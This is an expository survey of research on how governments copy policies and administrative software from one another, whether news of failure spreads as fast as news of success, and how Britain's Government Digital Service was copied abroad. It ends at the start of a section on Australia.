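# How governments copy automated administration from each other, and whether news of failure travels as fast as news of success

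## How policies spread between governments

Governments regularly copy laws, administrative methods and computer systems from one another, sometimes word for word. When Venezuela wrote a tax blacklist of foreign countries into law, its drafters copied the Mexican legislation so closely that the Venezuelan text mentioned the wishes of the Mexican legislature and the need to respect the Mexican constitution. Because Mexico's list had included Venezuela, Venezuela blacklisted itself. *Transnational diffusion* (Gilardi, 2012), a survey of research on how policies spread, retells the episode from work by the political scientist J. C. Sharman.

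Governments can copy software from each other as they copy blacklists, but the errors and assumptions inside a copied program are much harder to spot than another country's name left in a statute. Automated administration is the use of software to make, prepare or enforce government decisions about people. It ranges from simple programs that work out a pension from fixed rules to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and act in other systems instead of only answering questions.

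Policy diffusion happens when one government's choice changes the chance that another makes the same choice. *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2004) defined it in nearly these terms. If a system collapses in one country and a second country cancels its own plans as a result, that is also diffusion, although nobody has copied anything. Policy transfer is narrower and happens when a government deliberately uses a policy, system or institution from another place. The Venezuelan blacklist was a transfer from Mexico, the originator (the government where a model began), to Venezuela, the adopter.

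### Four reasons to copy

Researchers mostly sort the causes of policy diffusion into four mechanisms, each of which leads to a different expectation about what happens when a policy fails under the government that introduced it. The expectations below follow from the definitions of the mechanisms, and the evidence on how closely governments behave as expected is patchy.

Governments learn from each other when they copy a policy, or decide not to, because of evidence about its results elsewhere. After a failure, learning should make new adoptions rarer and lead some existing adopters to drop the policy. How much rarer adoptions become depends on what officials believed beforehand. In *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?*, Gilardi (2010) imagines three policymakers who see the same ten data points on tax cuts. One was sure that cuts lose revenue, one was sure that they raise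 it, and one had no firm view. All three update rationally but still end up with different beliefs. A minister convinced that fraud-detection software pays for itself could therefore take a damning audit seriously and still buy the software.

Emulation means copying a policy because it is admired or expected of a modern state, whatever its results. A failure then matters only if it damages the policy's reputation, and its timing probably matters a lot. Gilardi (2016), in *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research*, describes how advocates of a new policy have to make the case for it at first, but once it is widely accepted, its opponents have to make the case against it. A scandal after the second adoption might end the spread, whereas officials would be more likely to blame a scandal after the twentieth on poor local execution.

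Under competition, governments copy policies to avoid falling behind rivals for investment, trade or standing. This kind of copying can be expected to continue even after a policy fails where it began, as long as investors or others whose opinion matters still reward it. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons report in *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a book on the spread of market reforms, that rich countries followed the American corporate tax reform of 1986 despite evidence that it did not work.

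Coercion is copying under pressure from a lender, donor or stronger state, for example through conditions on loans. After a policy fails elsewhere, its spread by coercion depends mainly on whether the lender changes its mind. A government that has seen the failure may still adopt the policy, then let it lapse when the money stops. Gilardi doubts that pressure from above counts as diffusion, which happens between governments that watch each other, but includes it because much of the literature does. According to the survey, governments also sometimes use a lender's conditions as cover for unpopular reforms that they already wanted.

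### How researchers detect diffusion

Studies usually start from a pattern in which adoptions cluster in one region or within a few years, or follow an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat as few non-adopters remain. To turn the pattern into an estimate, most quantitative studies of the American states use the discrete-time event history model, which Berry and Berry (1990) brought into the field in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*.

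Time comes in years. For each year the researcher lists every government that has not yet adopted the policy, which is called the risk set. Each of these governments gets one row for that year, marked 1 if it adopts and 0 if it does not, and it leaves the data once it has adopted. The thing to explain is the hazard rate, the chance $P_{it}$ that government $i$ adopts in year $t$, given that it has not done so before. A common form is

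$$\log\frac{P_{it}}{1-P_{it}} = a + b\,X_{it} + c\,N_{it}$$

where $X_{it}$ stands for the government's own traits, such as its wealth or its deficit, and $N_{it}$ for earlier adoptions by its neighbours or by governments like it. The researcher estimates $a$, $b$ and $c$ from the rows. If $c$ is clearly above zero, adoption elsewhere goes with a higher chance of adoption here, even between governments whose measured traits are the same.

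Berry and Berry used a similar formula to study lottery adoptions in the 48 mainland states from 1964 to 1986. Adoptions were rare, making up about 3% of the rows in their data. For a state with average income, an average share of religious fundamentalists and moderate fiscal health, the estimated chance of adopting a lottery in an election year was 1.3% if no neighbouring state had one, 4.2% if two did and 23.4% if six did. Neighbours mattered most where politicians already had their own reasons to act. In the year after an election, for example, the estimated chance with six such neighbours was only 6.5%.

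DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, applied a model of this family to 602 state policies. They took the third of states closest to each state in geography, demography or politics, rather than counting neighbours, and measured how unusual the number of adopters in that group would be if the policy spread at random. If 16 states have adopted a policy and five of them are among a state's 15 nearest, that is about what chance would give, and the score is 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. If ten of them are, the score is 0.998. From the 1950s to the 1990s, geographic closeness predicted adoption best. Since 2000, the strongest predictor has been adoption by states under the same party's control. DellaVigna and Kim do not claim that these patterns are causal, because nearby states may adopt together after learning from each other or after a visit from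 the same lobbyist.

In a hypothetical example, 30 governments consider buying software that flags suspicious benefit claims. A researcher follows them for up to eight years and records 13 adoptions over 200 government-years at risk of adopting.

| Invented data | No neighbour has adopted | At least one neighbour has adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Budget in balance | 2 adoptions in 100 government-years (2%) | 1 in 50 (2%) |
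| Budget crisis | 2 in 10 (20%) | 8 in 40 (20%) |
| All | 4 in 110 (3.6%) | 9 in 90 (10%) |

Neighbours have no effect in a model that includes the budget, where $c$ is zero. A government in crisis buys the software one year in five whatever its neighbours have done. Neighbours appear to matter a good deal in the bottom row alone, and a model with no budget variable gives $c = 1.08$, which means that an adopting neighbour nearly triples the odds. This apparent effect arises because neighbours tend to share recessions, so crisis years and adopting neighbours often coincide. A researcher without budget data would mistake this pattern for diffusion.

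The dyadic version compares pairs of governments. Craig Volden borrowed it from research on wars, where the pair is the natural unit, and *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States* (Gilardi and Füglister 2008) is a practical guide to it. Each ordered pair gets one row per year, with one government as the possible receiver and the other as the possible sender, so thirty governments make 870 rows a year. A row is coded 1 if the receiver moves in year $t$ to a policy that the sender already had in year $t-1$. In the guide's made-up data on Swiss cantons, Zurich switches from policy 1 to policy 2 in 2002. Geneva and Bern both had policy 2 in 2001, so the Zurich–Geneva and Zurich–Bern rows are coded 1. Schwyz had policy 1, so the Zurich–Schwyz row is coded 0.

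Studying pairs of governments lets a researcher include facts about their relationship (a shared language, a shared lender) and about how well the policy worked for the sender. This allows a direct test of whether governments are less likely to follow a sender that had bad results. But a score of 1 means only that Zurich adopted a policy that Geneva and Bern already had, and doesn't show whether Zurich looked at either of them.

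The usual methods for studying how policies spread can easily miss governments that later abandon a policy. In the standard event history design, a government drops out of the data on the day it adopts the policy. The main database that DellaVigna and Kim used does not record whether a state later repealed a law, because repeals are rare.

### Copying or the same answer twice

Governments with the same problem may reach the same solution independently. Simmons and colleagues compare a shock that hits many countries at once to a rain squall, in which people put up their umbrellas without imitating each other. An ageing population or a wave of benefit fraud could similarly lead several governments to buy the same kind of software.

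In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) model governments choosing among policies whose ideological slant everyone knows but whose practical benefits are unknown at first. Governments choose in two periods, so results from the first can inform choices in the second. In one variant, each government learns only from its own experience. In the other, governments also learn from one another's experiments, and may wait and let others take the risk. Governments with strong ideological views adopt or refuse a policy regardless of the results, while the results can be decisive for moderate governments.

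Governments that learn from each other and governments that act alone look much alike from the outside. *Innovation Choices and Diffusion Patterns* (McCann 2014) lists leaders and laggards, S-curves, and clusters of adopters among neighbouring or similar states as patterns that can arise when governments act entirely alone. Much of what scholars had accepted as evidence of diffusion could therefore have arisen without it. Volden and colleagues found signs that point to learning from others. If governments learn from each other, success elsewhere should raise the chance of adoption, especially among moderates. Moderate governments should also become more willing to adopt a policy the longer other moderates keep it. When governments abandon a policy, similar governments should do so together, in a pattern that timing alone does not explain.

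Adam (2016), in *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*, used a computer simulation to test whether states that learn from their neighbours can be told apart from states that learn alone. Forty-nine simulated states on a seven-by-seven grid chose between two policies, one twice as effective as the other. All began with the worse policy and had ten chances to change, and Adam ran each version 100 times. When states could measure effectiveness exactly, about 20% of those that learned only from their own experience ended up with the better policy, against more than 90% of those that watched their neighbours, so the groups were easy to tell apart. When Adam added noise to the measurements, the isolated states formed clusters as well, and a standard regression detected influence between neighbours where the program allowed none.

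With noisy information, isolated states changed policy twice in only 4 of 4,900 cases. Among states that watched their neighbours, about 32% changed twice and another 31% three times, even though each change doubled the threshold for the next one. Adopting a system and then dropping it while the same party is in power is therefore better evidence of outside influence than a geographic cluster of adoptions. In real cases, though, a court ruling that binds several governments, or a supplier that withdraws a product, could also produce a run of abandonments without any learning.

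The remaining evidence comes from documents and people. Identical code, or a scoring formula with the same weights to the third decimal place, is close to proof of a common source, as was the mention of the Mexican constitution in the Venezuelan statute. It does not quite prove that one government copied another, because two governments that buy the same product from the same firm will share code even if neither knew of the other's purchase. A link is hard to deny when officials or consultants who built the first system then worked on the second. Study visits establish contact, but officials may still decide against adopting what they saw. Loan documents can show when a government came under pressure and from whom, but not whether it minded. Citations in a cabinet paper or a tender show which example officials had in mind, or which one they thought would persuade others.

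None of these traces shows for certain why a government copied another, and statistical studies do little better. Gilardi cites a review of more than 100 studies in which geographic closeness was used as a measure of learning ten times and of emulation eleven times. Refusals are even harder to study. A government that reads about a failure abroad and quietly drops its plans leaves no code, and perhaps only a cancelled tender or a remark in a parliamentary debate, so any count of responses to failure will probably miss some.

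### What counts as failure

A system described below counts as a failure if its owner abandoned the project, or if a court, auditor, official inquiry or published study found its results unlawful, harmful or well short of the stated aim. Complaints alone are not enough. This definition misses harmful systems that no one audits, and it will make countries with strong courts and auditors seem to fail more often than others.

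For each copied model, there are four questions to answer. Did the adopter take software, a formula, an organisational form or only a name? Did officials, consultants, a vendor or a lender carry it there? When did its failures become public? After that, did new governments keep signing up, and did existing users repair the system, keep it as it was or give it up? A government that signed its contract a year before the critical audit came out cannot have ignored the audit when it signed, so only its later actions can show whether the news reached it.

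## Studies of whether governments learn from failure as well as success

Governments sometimes copy what works elsewhere. Karch (2024), in *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States*, gives the example of a federal programme for insuring poor children, where state officials in the late 1990s and early 2000s learned how to provide the cover cost-effectively. Craig Volden had already shown that states were more likely to adopt versions of the programme that had succeeded in other states. Fewer researchers have studied whether governments also refuse or drop policies because they failed elsewhere, and their findings disagree.

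### States that dropped failing welfare policies

The clearest evidence that governments notice failure comes from American welfare reform. In 1996 the federal government replaced its main cash benefit for poor families with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, which left the states largely free to decide who was eligible, what recipients had to do and how to penalise those who did not comply. Many of these options were untried, so the fifty states began experimenting at about the same time with little idea of what would work.

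In *Failures* (2016), Volden followed the states' welfare-to-work policies from 1997 to 2002. He used the dyadic method to study when states abandoned policies rather than when they adopted them, taking pairs of states that both had a policy and asking whether one dropped it when it was failing in the other. He counted a policy as failing if the state did badly at moving welfare recipients into work, shrinking its welfare rolls or reducing poverty. A state was much more likely to abandon a policy that was failing in the other state.

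States learned more from states with similar politics. According to the Batten School's *New Research Confirms States’ Likelihood to Learn From One Another’s Failures*, a summary from Volden's own university, states more than 70 points apart on the ideology scale were far less likely to learn from each other. Conservative states showed no significant tendency to drop policies that had failed in liberal ones.

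States with professional legislatures, where members earn almost $100,000 a year, were also more likely to drop a policy early than states with citizen legislatures, where members earn less than $10,000. Volden told his university that states learn from each other's failures "only if they have highly professional state legislatures". The article's abstract makes the weaker claim that such learning is more common in those states.

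Employment and poverty depend on the economy as well as on welfare rules, so a state's policy could appear to be failing because a large employer had closed. Random errors like this would normally make the link between one state's failure and another's decision look weaker than it is. Shared slumps are a bigger worry, because they could lead neighbouring states to change course together. The finding on ideology counts somewhat against this explanation, since a recession can hit two states whether or not their politicians agree. But states with similar politics are often neighbours, so they may also share slumps.

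Elections may also explain some of the reversals. In a preliminary paper on the same welfare reform, Bernecker and Gathmann (2012) found that concern about re-election affected both whether states experimented and whether they reversed what they had tried.

Welfare reform was probably an easy case for learning. The states began at the same time, had comparable policies and could all look up the same few statistics. A government that wants to know how well another country's fraud-detection software works rarely has any of these advantages.

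### Governments that ignored evidence of harm

Lee and Strang (2006), in *The International Diffusion of Public-Sector Downsizing*, reached nearly the opposite result for a different kind of policy. They studied changes in the number of government employees between 1980 and 1997 in 26 member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. Governments imitated changes in the United States, and countries that were close to each other or traded heavily also influenced one another.

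Governments followed nearby countries that cut public employment but not those that expanded it. They also acted on evidence that cuts were good for the economy and ignored evidence that they were harmful. Lee and Strang attribute both patterns to the ideas that dominated public debate at the time, which included a theory of why a smaller state should do better. A government that accepted this theory could treat good results as confirmation and dismiss bad ones as exceptions.

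Lee and Strang measured results by economic growth, the health of the budget and the trade balance, but Gilardi doubts that these are the main goals of public-sector reform. A minister who cut the payroll to shrink the state might not count slow growth as a failure. But this can't fully explain why governments responded less to bad results, because the same indicators did influence them when they showed that cuts had helped.

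Gilardi's own study suggests that ideology decides which results a government attends to. It covers cuts in unemployment benefits in 18 OECD countries, measured by the replacement rate, which is the share of their former wage that unemployed workers receive. Fifteen of the countries had cut this rate from its peak after 1975, seven of them by more than ten percentage points. The cuts were unpopular. In a 1996 survey of 13 OECD countries, an average of only 22.5% of respondents wanted their government to spend less on these benefits. A government thinking about a cut could therefore look abroad to see whether cuts had reduced unemployment and whether the politicians who made them had stayed in office.

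Gilardi also used pairs of countries, and counted a cut as possible copying if the other country had cut its benefits in its last completed electoral term. After he removed pairs with nothing to copy, 3,332 observations remained. He then examined how the chance of copying changed with the results in the country that had cut first.

Governments made up entirely of left-wing parties were about seven percentage points more likely to copy a cut if unemployment had fallen in the other country than if it had risen. Right-wing governments showed no such response. Left and right were about equally likely to copy a cut where unemployment had fallen, but the left was about 14 points less likely to copy one where it had risen. Right-wing governments paid more attention to elections. Those that held every cabinet post were about four points more likely to copy a cut when the governing party abroad had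 done well at the polls.

Only 18.7% of the observations combined a fall in unemployment with a gain in votes for the governing party, so most governments that looked abroad saw mixed results and had to decide whether employment or votes mattered more. Karch draws the same distinction between policy success and political success for the American states, where lawmakers may copy a measure because they expect it to help them win re-election.

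The finding about elections is more robust than the one about unemployment. Gilardi reran his analysis several times, counting only larger cuts each time. When he left out cuts of less than three-quarters of a percentage point, left-wing and right-wing governments no longer differed to a statistically significant degree in how they responded to unemployment, but they still differed in how they responded to election results. He had no direct measure of what ministers believed, so he used the party in power as a stand-in.

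If the pattern holds for software, a scandal over automated benefit decisions would influence some governments mainly through what happened to the ministers responsible. Those governments might not see a system that wrongly accused thousands of people as a failure if nobody lost an election over it.

### Experiments on how officials take in bad news

Studies of past decisions cannot fully separate learning from coincidence. According to *How Do Public Officials Learn about Policy?*, a field experiment on policy diffusion, governments of the same party may try the same solutions because their voters have similar interests and demands. An experiment removes this explanation because the researcher decides who sees which information.

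In *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, Butler, Volden and colleagues (2015) surveyed local officials across the United States, briefly describing policies tried in other communities and asking whether the officials wanted to learn more. Officials whose ideology inclined them against a policy were less willing to learn about it. Emphasising that the policy had succeeded, or that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere, could overcome this reluctance. Politicians who dislike a policy may therefore never read the evaluation of its results. The surveys measured only interest, however, and officials who ask for more information may not act on it.

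*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) examines the next step, when officials have the results in front of them. Most respondents came from World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, where government staff, aid agency employees and researchers planned evaluations of development programmes.

Vivalt and Coville compare these people with an ideal learner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Suppose an official expects a programme to have an effect of $\mu_{t-1}$ and then sees a study that found an effect of $Y$. The new expectation should be

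$$\mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + k\,(Y - \mu_{t-1}), \qquad k = \frac{v_{t-1}^2}{v_{t-1}^2 + v_Y^2}$$

Here $v_{t-1}^2$ is the variance of the official's own belief, which is large if the official is unsure, and $v_Y^2$ is the variance of the study's estimate, which is large if the study is imprecise. The weight $k$ ranges from near 0, for an official who is very sure and ignores the study, to near 1, for an official who has no firm view and adopts its result.

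Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 3 percentage points, and this belief and the study are equally uncertain, so that $k$ is 0.5. A study that finds an effect of 5 points should raise the expectation to 4, and one that finds an effect of 1 point should lower it to 2. The two results are equally surprising and should change the official's expectation by the same amount.

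Vivalt and Coville call departing from this rule in favour of good news "asymmetric optimism". In their model, a person treats a result of $Y$ as if it were $Y + \gamma$. Their median estimate of $\gamma$ was 0.23. With that value, the official in the example treats 5 as 5.23 and 1 as 1.23, so the official's expectation rises by about 1.1 points after the good news and falls by about 0.9 after the bad news.

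In the experiment, respondents used sliders to rate the likelihood of different effects of a hypothetical cash transfer or school meals programme. They then saw invented results, including one that was two points above or below what they expected, and moved the sliders again. The researchers chose at random whether the surprise was good or bad and how precise the results appeared. The odds that a respondent gave the new results more than half the weight were about twice as high after good news as after bad news.

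The effect of good news was smaller and not statistically significant when the analysis included only responses with weights between 0 and 1, the range expected of a person who follows the formula. Only 55% of the calculated weights fell in that range. Respondents also seemed to pay too little attention to how imprecise a study was, though the evidence for this was even weaker.

Vivalt and Coville simulated how the two biases would together affect a typical respondent who sees six studies of the same programme, about as many as most topics in development economics have. The respondent ends up expecting an effect of 4.5 percentage points, nearly 10% more than the 4.1 an unbiased learner with the same starting beliefs would expect. The respondent is also too confident. The range they think is 95% likely to contain the true effect is 2.2 points wide, 31% narrower than the unbiased learner's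 3.2. The biases persisted even as the number of simulated studies approached 50, so a programme with many mixed evaluations could look better to officials than one with few.

How far to trust these figures depends partly on who answered. At the main workshops, 162 of 526 eligible attendees (31%) completed the survey, or 37% counting replies collected afterwards. Much of the shortfall arose because the interviewers could work only during breaks and lunch. Vivalt and Coville also surveyed staff at the two banks' headquarters and people they contacted by e-mail, though only 10% of those e-mailed took part. Only 21% of the 400 respondents were policymakers. They expected larger effects than the researchers did and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. But they were not significantly more biased than the researchers in how they handled new results.

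The bad news was also fairly mild. Someone who expected a gain of 3 points was told the gain was 1. The experiment is therefore only a rough guide to how the same people would respond to a report that a system had taken money from families entitled to it.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, found no such bias among Brazilian officials. The 764 participants, mostly mayors, came from 579 municipalities. Each estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town, then had the chance to learn the result of a real study from Jamaica, Colombia or the United States. The officials were willing to give up an average of 45 of their 100 lottery tickets, which the researchers valued at about $36, to see a result, though most received it for free. On average, they gave about two-thirds of the weight to their earlier belief and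 one-third to the study.

They changed their views as much after disappointing results as after encouraging ones. Large studies influenced them more than small ones, though the difference was probably smaller than Bayes' rule would require. Results from poorer countries influenced them no more than results from the United States. Individual responses varied widely. About 28% did not change their view at all, and 15% moved away from the result they had just seen.

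The results may differ from those of the workshop experiment partly because of the choice of studies. The two small studies, from Michigan and Jamaica, found large effects and raised the officials' expectations on average, while the two large ones, from Colombia and the United States as a whole, lowered them. Bad news therefore tended to come from the studies that officials found more convincing, which could have hidden a modest tendency to discount it. Vivalt and Coville avoided this problem by randomizing both the direction and the precision of the news. However, the Brazilian officials saw real results, and most of them could act on those results at home.

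In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues tested whether information changes what governments do. They took 1,818 municipalities whose mayors were attending a national convention and invited a random group of these mayors to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers, which earlier studies had found effective. Nearly 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of municipalities in the control group sent such letters, and attending the session had raised the chance of sending them by 10 percentage points.

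This is strong evidence that officials act on research when someone brings it to them. But the letters were cheap, simple and successful, and the experiment had no session where mayors heard that something they already used did not work. The effect also shows that good news spreads slowly when no one delivers it. The studies behind the session dated from 1996 to 2017, and most municipalities in the control group still did not send the letters.

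### Policies that did not spread

Most diffusion research starts from policies that many governments adopted, because those provide enough data. Critics call the resulting distortion pro-innovation bias. It is a serious problem here because such samples leave out policies that other governments rejected after watching them fail.

Karch, Nicholson-Crotty and colleagues (2016) measured the distortion. They cite a review of studies of 23 policies in the American states, each adopted by just over 29 states on average. To see every attempt, including unsuccessful ones, they studied interstate compacts, formal agreements that states may join to deal with shared problems. Of the 43 compacts open to the whole country, 20 had ten members or fewer and five had only one. All 50 states joined the original compact on juveniles, while only Illinois, Michigan and Nebraska joined one on insurance receivership.

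Karch and colleagues ran the same event history model twice, once on all 43 compacts and once on the 19 that at least 20 states had joined, which is the kind of sample researchers normally use. The apparent influence of neighbouring states was more than twice as large in the sample of popular compacts as in the full set, and the effect of a compact's complexity was more than four times as large. The number of states that had already joined, a common stand-in for learning, had almost twice as much effect in the full set, and the involvement of professional associations made a difference only there.

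Joining a compact differs from buying a computer system or changing welfare rules, so these ratios may not apply to other policies. Even so, research on popular policies probably overstates how much governments follow their neighbours and understates how much they learn from earlier adopters. A count of earlier adopters does not measure how the policy turned out for them, so even the full set of compacts cannot show whether bad results put anyone off.

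Some researchers study policies that did not transfer, which they call negative cases. Henderson, in *Theorizing Negative Cases of Policy Transfer and Diffusion through Policy Learning*, found that they disagree about what the term means and that many do not define it. He counts a case as negative if officials seriously considered a policy from elsewhere but the process broke down or ended without adoption. Without the requirement of serious consideration, every country that lacks a policy would count as having rejected it. Evidence that officials considered a policy might be a briefing note, a white paper or a survey of how other governments handle the same problem.

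Henderson describes three routes to a negative case. Officials may be unable to learn properly about the policy. They may learn about it but be unable to apply the lesson, for example because it doesn't fit their institutions. Or they may study the policy and decide to avoid it, which he calls applying a negative lesson. Only the last route is evidence that news of a failure had an effect.

His review includes such a case from Australia, where Heather Lovell studied mandatory smart meters, which record electricity use and report it automatically. The programme failed, and other governments learned from it and decided not to adopt it. Another study looked at agencies that assess medical treatments in central and eastern Europe. Networks of experts had seemed influential in countries that set up such an agency, but the Czech case, where the transfer did not happen, showed that politics could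 limit them, so a researcher who looked only at the successes would have overrated their influence.

Cases in which a negative lesson stopped a policy take a long time to find and are hard to count. Henderson reviews only a few, mostly from Europe and other Western countries, where records are usually easier to get. They can show that this sometimes happens, but not how often.

### Why the findings conflict

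The studies measured different reactions to different kinds of bad news, which accounts for some of the disagreement.

| Study | Who could learn | Bad news | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volden | US states that already had the policy | Poor results on work, welfare rolls or poverty in another state | Dropped the policy more often |
| Lee and Strang | 26 OECD governments | Poor economic results after job cuts elsewhere | Ignored it |
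| Gilardi | 18 OECD governments | Higher unemployment, or lost votes, after benefit cuts elsewhere | Left responded to unemployment, right to votes |
| Vivalt and Coville | Government staff, aid workers and researchers | A smaller effect than expected, shown by the researchers | Moved less than after good news |
| Hjort and colleagues | Brazilian municipal officials | A smaller effect than expected, shown by the researchers | Moved as far as after good news |

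Prior belief probably explains most of the difference between Volden's findings and those of Lee and Strang. States began welfare reform with little knowledge of which rules would work, so each bad result could change minds. Supporters of a smaller public sector had a theory and a political programme before the evidence came in. By the updating formula, people with firm beliefs should change them little after any single result, whether good or bad. But Lee and Strang found that governments acted on the good results. Firm beliefs alone can't explain that, so something else must contribute, perhaps the political usefulness of good examples.

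Vivalt and Coville found no relationship between how large an effect people expected and how strongly they favoured good news. This preference may therefore be a general habit rather than a defence of a favourite policy.

A government's capacity may also affect how much it learns. Volden found more learning in states with professional legislatures, whose members have time to study other states' results. More expertise may not make people judge evidence more fairly, though, since the researchers at the workshops were about as biased as the policymakers. If both findings are right, professional legislatures probably help because their members look for results at all. Capacity seems to matter less for inventing policies, as measures of it do not predict which American states introduce new ones.

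Results also have to be visible before anyone can learn from them. Volden's states could compare published figures, and the officials in the experiments were shown the findings. Shipan and Volden (2021), in *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)*, argue that good policies spread and bad ones fall away among the American states only if states learn from each other. This takes experiments that others can observe, time to see how they turn out, and policymakers with the expertise and the incentive to care. Learning suffers when a policy is complex or fits badly with existing practice, when politicians give in to their biases, or when institutions cannot build up expertise. States may then fall back on competition, imitation and coercion, which can spread a bad policy as easily as a good one.

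By this account, a policy's harm to the people it affects does little to slow its spread unless other governments can see the harm and have a reason to respond. Governments also have less time to learn of any harm, at least in the United States, where states have adopted new policies faster since 2000 than before. Even a well-intentioned state has little evidence to use if it copies a law within two years of its first appearance.

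Administrative software seems hard to learn from by these standards. It is complex, and it often has to fit old databases and local law. Its mistakes are spread across thousands of decisions, so an outsider may see nothing wrong until a court or auditor collects them. The suppliers and agencies that can see the errors earlier often have reasons to keep quiet. Shipan and Volden's theory therefore predicts that flawed systems will spread easily until some public body exposes them, and less easily afterwards if governments still deciding have the staff to follow the news. However, their account concerns American states in general and does not test the theory on software.

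Few diffusion studies deal directly with digital systems. One exception, *Building on Success*, followed the spread of online services and of internet contact between citizens and government in the American states over the first seven years of the 2000s. States that had already moved further online kept building on that lead. Adoption was also more likely where state leaders took part in professional networks and where the governor had strong formal powers. The study concludes that online government spread by emulation, as uncontroversial policies tend to.

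This fits the finding by Karch and colleagues that professional associations matter more than samples of popular policies suggest. It also gives some reason to expect that digital models will spread through conferences and contacts between officials, where people tend to present their successes. But the study tested political, economic, demographic and ideological influences on adoption, none of which measures whether the online services worked in the states that had them first.

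A test like Volden's would need a yearly record of which governments used a given system and how well it performed in each place. Routine statistics supplied the performance data for welfare policy, but for software that scores or sanctions people, the data often have to come from court rulings, audits and inquiries, which may appear years after other governments have signed their own contracts.

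## Britain's Government Digital Service and its copies abroad

Britain set up the Government Digital Service (GDS) in 2011 as a central team to improve its websites and online services. Other governments' copying of GDS is unusually well documented because GDS published its code, blogged about its work and lent them staff. A team like this designs the forms, identity checks and shared software that departments use when they decide who receives a pension or a visa.

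### How the British unit worked

From the 1980s, British governments handed much of their computing to a few large suppliers on long contracts, and kept too few experts to judge what they were buying. *Digital government units* (Clarke, 2019), which compares the first six such units, puts the government's IT bill at more than £16 billion a year by 2009. In 2011 a parliamentary committee called the arrangements "a Recipe for Rip Offs".

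Francis Maude, minister for the Cabinet Office from 2010 to 2015, backed the new Government Digital Service (GDS) and gave it unusual powers. It controlled IT spending and hiring across government. It also wrote a service standard that departments had to meet to get money for an online service. One point of the standard required each service to report, on a common dashboard, its cost per transaction, its completion rate, its user satisfaction and the share of people who used it online.

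GDS's best-known product was GOV.UK, a single website for the whole government. Departments wrote the pages, and GDS supplied the code, the templates and the design. GDS released rough early versions and changed them as people used them. The Design Museum in London named GOV.UK its Design of the Year in 2013. GDS claimed to have saved the government £1.7 billion in 2014 alone, and by 2017 it had 653 staff and a budget of about $140 million.

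GDS's harder projects went less well. GOV.UK Verify was a shared service for checking people's identity online, meant to spare each department from building its own. In 2017 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending in Britain, found that some departments could not adopt Verify easily or quickly and had kept using and building their own systems. GDS also picked 25 services to rebuild as showpieces. It expected benefits to exceed development costs within ten years for 12 of them, and costs to exceed benefits for another ten.

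Clarke partly blames departments that lacked the skills to use what GDS gave them. Units like GDS also tend to start with easy projects to justify their funding early. A foreign government looking at Britain in 2014 would therefore have seen the prize and the savings, but not yet that ten of the showpieces were unlikely to pay for themselves.

### What other governments could take

Maude promoted GDS to other governments in person. Former GDS leaders ran a consulting firm, Public Digital, which advised similar units abroad. Britain also helped found the D5, a club of five governments that considered themselves the most digitally advanced. Staff, often senior ones, also moved between the units.

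These people brought a way of working that was easy to copy. All six units in Clarke's study build services in short cycles and test them on users, break big contracts into smaller ones, prefer open-source code and try to share components between departments. They also copied the atmosphere, including casual clothes and walls covered in Post-it notes. Officials in the Canadian province of Ontario used the GOV.UK source code and consulted GDS, although they had adopted short development cycles and cloud computing before GDS formally existed.

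The minister's support and the power over budgets were much harder to copy. When GDS started, almost no central body was already doing its work, because British departments had mostly run their own IT with little central coordination. Canada already had chief information officers and government-wide service programmes from the early 2000s, and its new unit had to share the work with them. In the United States several central bodies divided the work.

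| Unit | Created | Hold over departments |
|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service, Britain | 2011 | Controlled IT spending and hiring, set binding standards |
| US Digital Service | 2014 | Worked on projects that the White House or agencies gave it |
| 18F, United States | 2014 | Charged agencies for each project, like a consultancy |
| Digital Transformation Office, Australia | 2015 | Set standards from the centre |
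| Canadian Digital Service | 2017 | Offered help and guidance |
| Ontario Digital Service | 2017 | Offered help and guidance |

The difference shows in how the units wrote to departments. GDS told them what they "must" do to pass an assessment. The American units said their web design standards could save an agency time and money but were not a requirement.

The American units also had a domestic cause. The government founded the US Digital Service after HealthCare.gov, the website for President Obama's health insurance reform, failed on its launch day. Contractors had been paid $500 million for the site. The government might have created a central team of engineers without the British example, though that example gave it a template. Canada's copying is easier to establish, because its March 2017 budget named GDS and two of its American copies, the US Digital Service and 18F, as the models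 for its new unit. A co-founder of 18F later ran the Canadian unit. He had dismissed an inspector general's 2017 findings that 18F broke its parent agency's IT security rules, saying they concerned compliance, not security.

It is still unclear whether a unit of this kind improves digital services. Estonia and New Zealand, two other founders of the D5, did well without one. New Zealand relied on a committee of deputy chief executives from nine agencies, which had no engineers of its own. Clarke suggests that any improvement may come from the methods, whoever applies them, and judges that governments have little evidence for expecting a unit to solve their digital problems. Even the British unit's powers may have harmed it as much as they helped. Departments resented them, rumours that GDS would be closed kept returning, and many senior staff left from 2015 onwards.

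On this evidence the units spread mainly by emulation, since governments adopted a form they admired before anyone had shown that the form itself produced the results. The British audit did not obviously slow the spread. Canada and Ontario set up their units the year it came out, and Nova Scotia and France followed with similar units or reforms. But the audit criticised particular programmes and advised GDS to be clearer about its role, so an official who read it could reasonably have concluded that the model needed adjusting.

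### Australia's single website

Australia copied the most from GDS, and one part of what it copied collapsed within about a year. In July 2015 Malcolm Turnbull, then communications minister and an admirer of GDS, launched a Digital Transformation Office modelled on it.

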